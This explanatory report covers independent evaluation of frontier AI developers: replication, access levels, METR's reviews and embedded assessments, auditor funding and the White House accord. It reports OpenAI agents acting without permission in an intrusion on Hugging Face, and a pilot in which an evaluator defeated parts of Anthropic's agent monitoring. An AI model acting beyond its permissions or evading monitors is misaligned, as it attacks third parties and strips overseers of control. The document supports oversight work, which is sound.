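Outsiders learn much more if the developer also shares its result for each question. Suppose a developer reports 60% on 200 questions, and an outsider who reruns the test gets 52%. From the totals alone, the gap has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so chance could explain it. But suppose the results for each question show that the two runs agree on 172. Of the other 28, the model got 22 right only in the developer's run and 6 right only in the outsider's. If nothing had changed between the runs, those 28 should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.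 The outsider has good evidence that something differed, but can't tell from these results what it was.

A successful replication shows that the described test produces the reported score, but not that the test was good or that the developer ran it only once. A review of the developer's methods can help assess the test's quality. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, examining how the company had tested whether someone could retrain it to be dangerous. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, so a proposal for three months of laboratory work would have been out of scope.

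### Levels of access

In the same paper, Charnock and colleagues sort external access into three levels, based on both how deeply evaluators can examine a model and how much the developer tells them.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's tests | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("black-box") | Ask questions and read the answers | Basic assurances | Minor updates and low-risk models |
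| 2 ("grey-box") | See some internal numbers and retrain the model on chosen data | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Large jumps in ability |
| 3 ("white-box") | See all of the model's inner workings | Full reports and transcripts | Releases that depend on the result |

Grey-box access can make a test more precise. A model chooses each word by giving every candidate a probability. Suppose it has a 30% chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A black-box evaluator who asks ten times will usually see between one and five right answers, which gives only a rough estimate of that chance. If the model answers without reasoning first, a grey-box evaluator can read the 30% directly.

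For replication, though, information from the developer matters more than depth of access. An outsider who can only query the model can still repeat most tests if the developer shares its test questions, settings and scoring rules. Deeper access is more useful for finding abilities that the developer's test missed. A level 1 evaluator can run its own test but gets too little information to properly repeat the developer's.

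Access also creates risks for developers. Evaluators can use a model's internal probabilities to work out its size, and those who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with restricted interfaces, on-site reading rooms, confidentiality agreements and accounts that expire.

Time is often the tightest limit on outside testing. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, testers mostly have to use the tools they already have, and can't easily repeat a test that goes wrong. But if testing takes longer, the developer may keep changing the model, and the testers may end up with results for a version that nobody will use.

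### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided what non-public information of theirs METR could release, and METR wrote the public report.

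The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. Under some earlier agreements, it had needed a company's approval before publishing an evaluation.

METR acknowledged the weaknesses of this arrangement. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR told readers about removals only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It said its work depends on good relationships with them. One reader of METR's summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

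The most worrying term allowed any company to leave silently before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked its private report and withdrew. METR could fix this by naming all the participants at the start.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They planned to spend two days there at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

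| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Dates | OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July; nearly all the records were from 7 July or later |
| Questions | Seven, one of them added by OpenAI; they excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the quality of its own investigation |
| Main model | The investigators could not query it |
| Records | No direct access to OpenAI's systems, but the investigators could ask for more data |
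| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not the general scope and terms |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models |

OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could only read records of what the model had done. They couldn't replicate its behavior or run it under different conditions to find out why it had acted that way.

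Critics argued that METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill for future access and free computing, so OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without submitting to a truly independent one. They have a strong case, because OpenAI chose the dates and excluded its own safeguards, which kept some of the most important questions away from the investigators, however honest they were.

The investigators acknowledged being conscious that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. But they stood by their conclusions and reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to them beyond what the report noted. They also praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when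 asked.

Their dealings over the data support that account. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators reported that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a broader one, which brought the total to about 1,300. To check the new set, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcripts behind them. They concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check helps outsiders test whether a company has handed over most of what they asked for, but it can't reveal records missing from both the messages and the transcripts.

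The investigators also needed AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had been involved in the incident. These agents made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported the investigators' warning that relying on these agents could weaken the investigation. Another developer's model might have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential records outside the company or run a rival's model on its own systems.

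Even a limited inquiry can address questions that a company's own report leaves out. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI's 37-page report omitted the specific prompt it gave the agents. One of the seven questions in METR's 91-page report concerned the agents' prompts and instructions.

### Evaluators who stay longer

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month by Charnock and colleagues, proposes terms for such arrangements and compares them to on-site inspections in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

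Under one proposal, evaluators would stay in place continuously and have the same access as senior alignment researchers or employees who do similar risk assessments. A developer that refused a request for information would have to give the evaluator a specific reason. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the redactions affected its conclusions. The developer would then publish a plan for acting on the recommendations. Serious problems that it left unresolved would go to its board and, eventually, to a government body.

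The proposal focuses on how companies monitor and restrict their internal agents, and on whether their models are aligned. But the same access could also help verify ordinary test results, because an evaluator who can read a company's logs can count the test runs the company discarded.

Charnock and colleagues concede that evaluators inside a company will see more trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and that hosting them takes staff time. They suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they join a competitor.

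In an early pilot in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about.

METR returned to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

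Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators reported that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

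The access still exposed a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed "plausible". From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

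METR has criticised Anthropic before without losing its access. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and wording of a survey about how people used the model. Anthropic gave METR access again three months later. That is encouraging, though a less prominent evaluator might not have been invited back.

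On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to the fuller access, but because the pledge was voluntary, outsiders can do little except complain if it doesn't.

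### Do companies act on outside findings?

A good evaluation may achieve little if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looks for public evidence that companies respond. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings about frontier models. They narrowed these to 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

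Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly linked to the finding. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

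The 86% of problems with no documented response may include some that companies fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator. Companies often have reasons to keep quiet, since announcing a new filter can reveal to attackers that the old one was weak. The study does show that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company fixed the problem. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote both of the proposals on external access described above, so he had already argued for closer outside scrutiny.

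Requiring developers to respond to evaluators' findings would address this more directly than more testing. For each serious finding, the developer could have, say, 30 days to tell the evaluator whether it accepts the finding, what it has changed, and how to check the fix. It could delay publishing the response if the details would help attackers.

### The White House accord

According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to form internal safety teams. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's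 name for all AI.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for the auditors, so a company could hire an auditor before anyone knows exactly what the auditor should check.

The accord also doesn't specify what the auditors will publish. If they report only to the company that hired them, the public will learn little more than that an audit took place. Illinois' annual compliance audits won't necessarily give the public more information.

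*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests that auditors share different parts of their findings with different groups. The developer and a body that oversees the auditors would get the full report. Businesses that use the model would get the findings relevant to them, without the developer's trade secrets. The public would get a statement of the result and of the evaluation's scope and limitations.

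The word "audit" can describe anything from a quick reading of company documents to months of testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. If auditors had to state the level they had reached, companies would find it harder to present a brief review as a thorough one.

### Who pays and who chooses

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The external evaluations came from a small group of evaluators that worked with several developers, and developers funded some of the evaluators they used. An evaluator that relies on a developer for income has a reason to avoid offending it.

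METR refuses fees for these assessments but accepts free computing, as it did from OpenAI. The alternative to developers' support is often philanthropy, which also comes from a few sources. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators had been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI safety. A funder's worldview could affect which risks an evaluator studies, but it doesn't give the evaluator a reason to please the company whose results it checks, which is the bigger danger.

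*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a common fund that developers pay into but don't control. A protected reserve in the fund would pay for work by a body that had no part in the original evaluation.

Payment matters less if the developer can't choose its evaluator. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and five auditors each have an independent 30% chance of missing it. A developer that hires one at random has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it can privately hire all five and publish only the best result, the chance rises to 83%. Publishing the best of 27 model variants exploits chance in the same way. A public body could assign auditors, or developers could be required to disclose every auditor they hire, including those they dismiss.

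Legal protection is weak for outsiders in all three arrangements. Companies can close the accounts of researchers who break their terms of use, even if the researchers are looking for safety problems. Stanford HAI, describing a review of seven major AI companies' policies, notes that many companies also block requests that researchers need to make. A law could protect people who test products in good faith and responsibly report what they find. The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 doesn't extend to contractors, so an embedded evaluator with the same access as an employee probably wouldn't have the same legal rights.

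There may also be too few evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few third parties are qualified and that the field lacks technical standards. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. If each area takes two and a half people, as METR's work at Anthropic roughly suggests, covering the three areas in the embedded-assessment proposal at all six companies in the accord would take about 45 people full time. That is a small number compared with the companies' own staff, but these people would need skills that the companies pay very well for.
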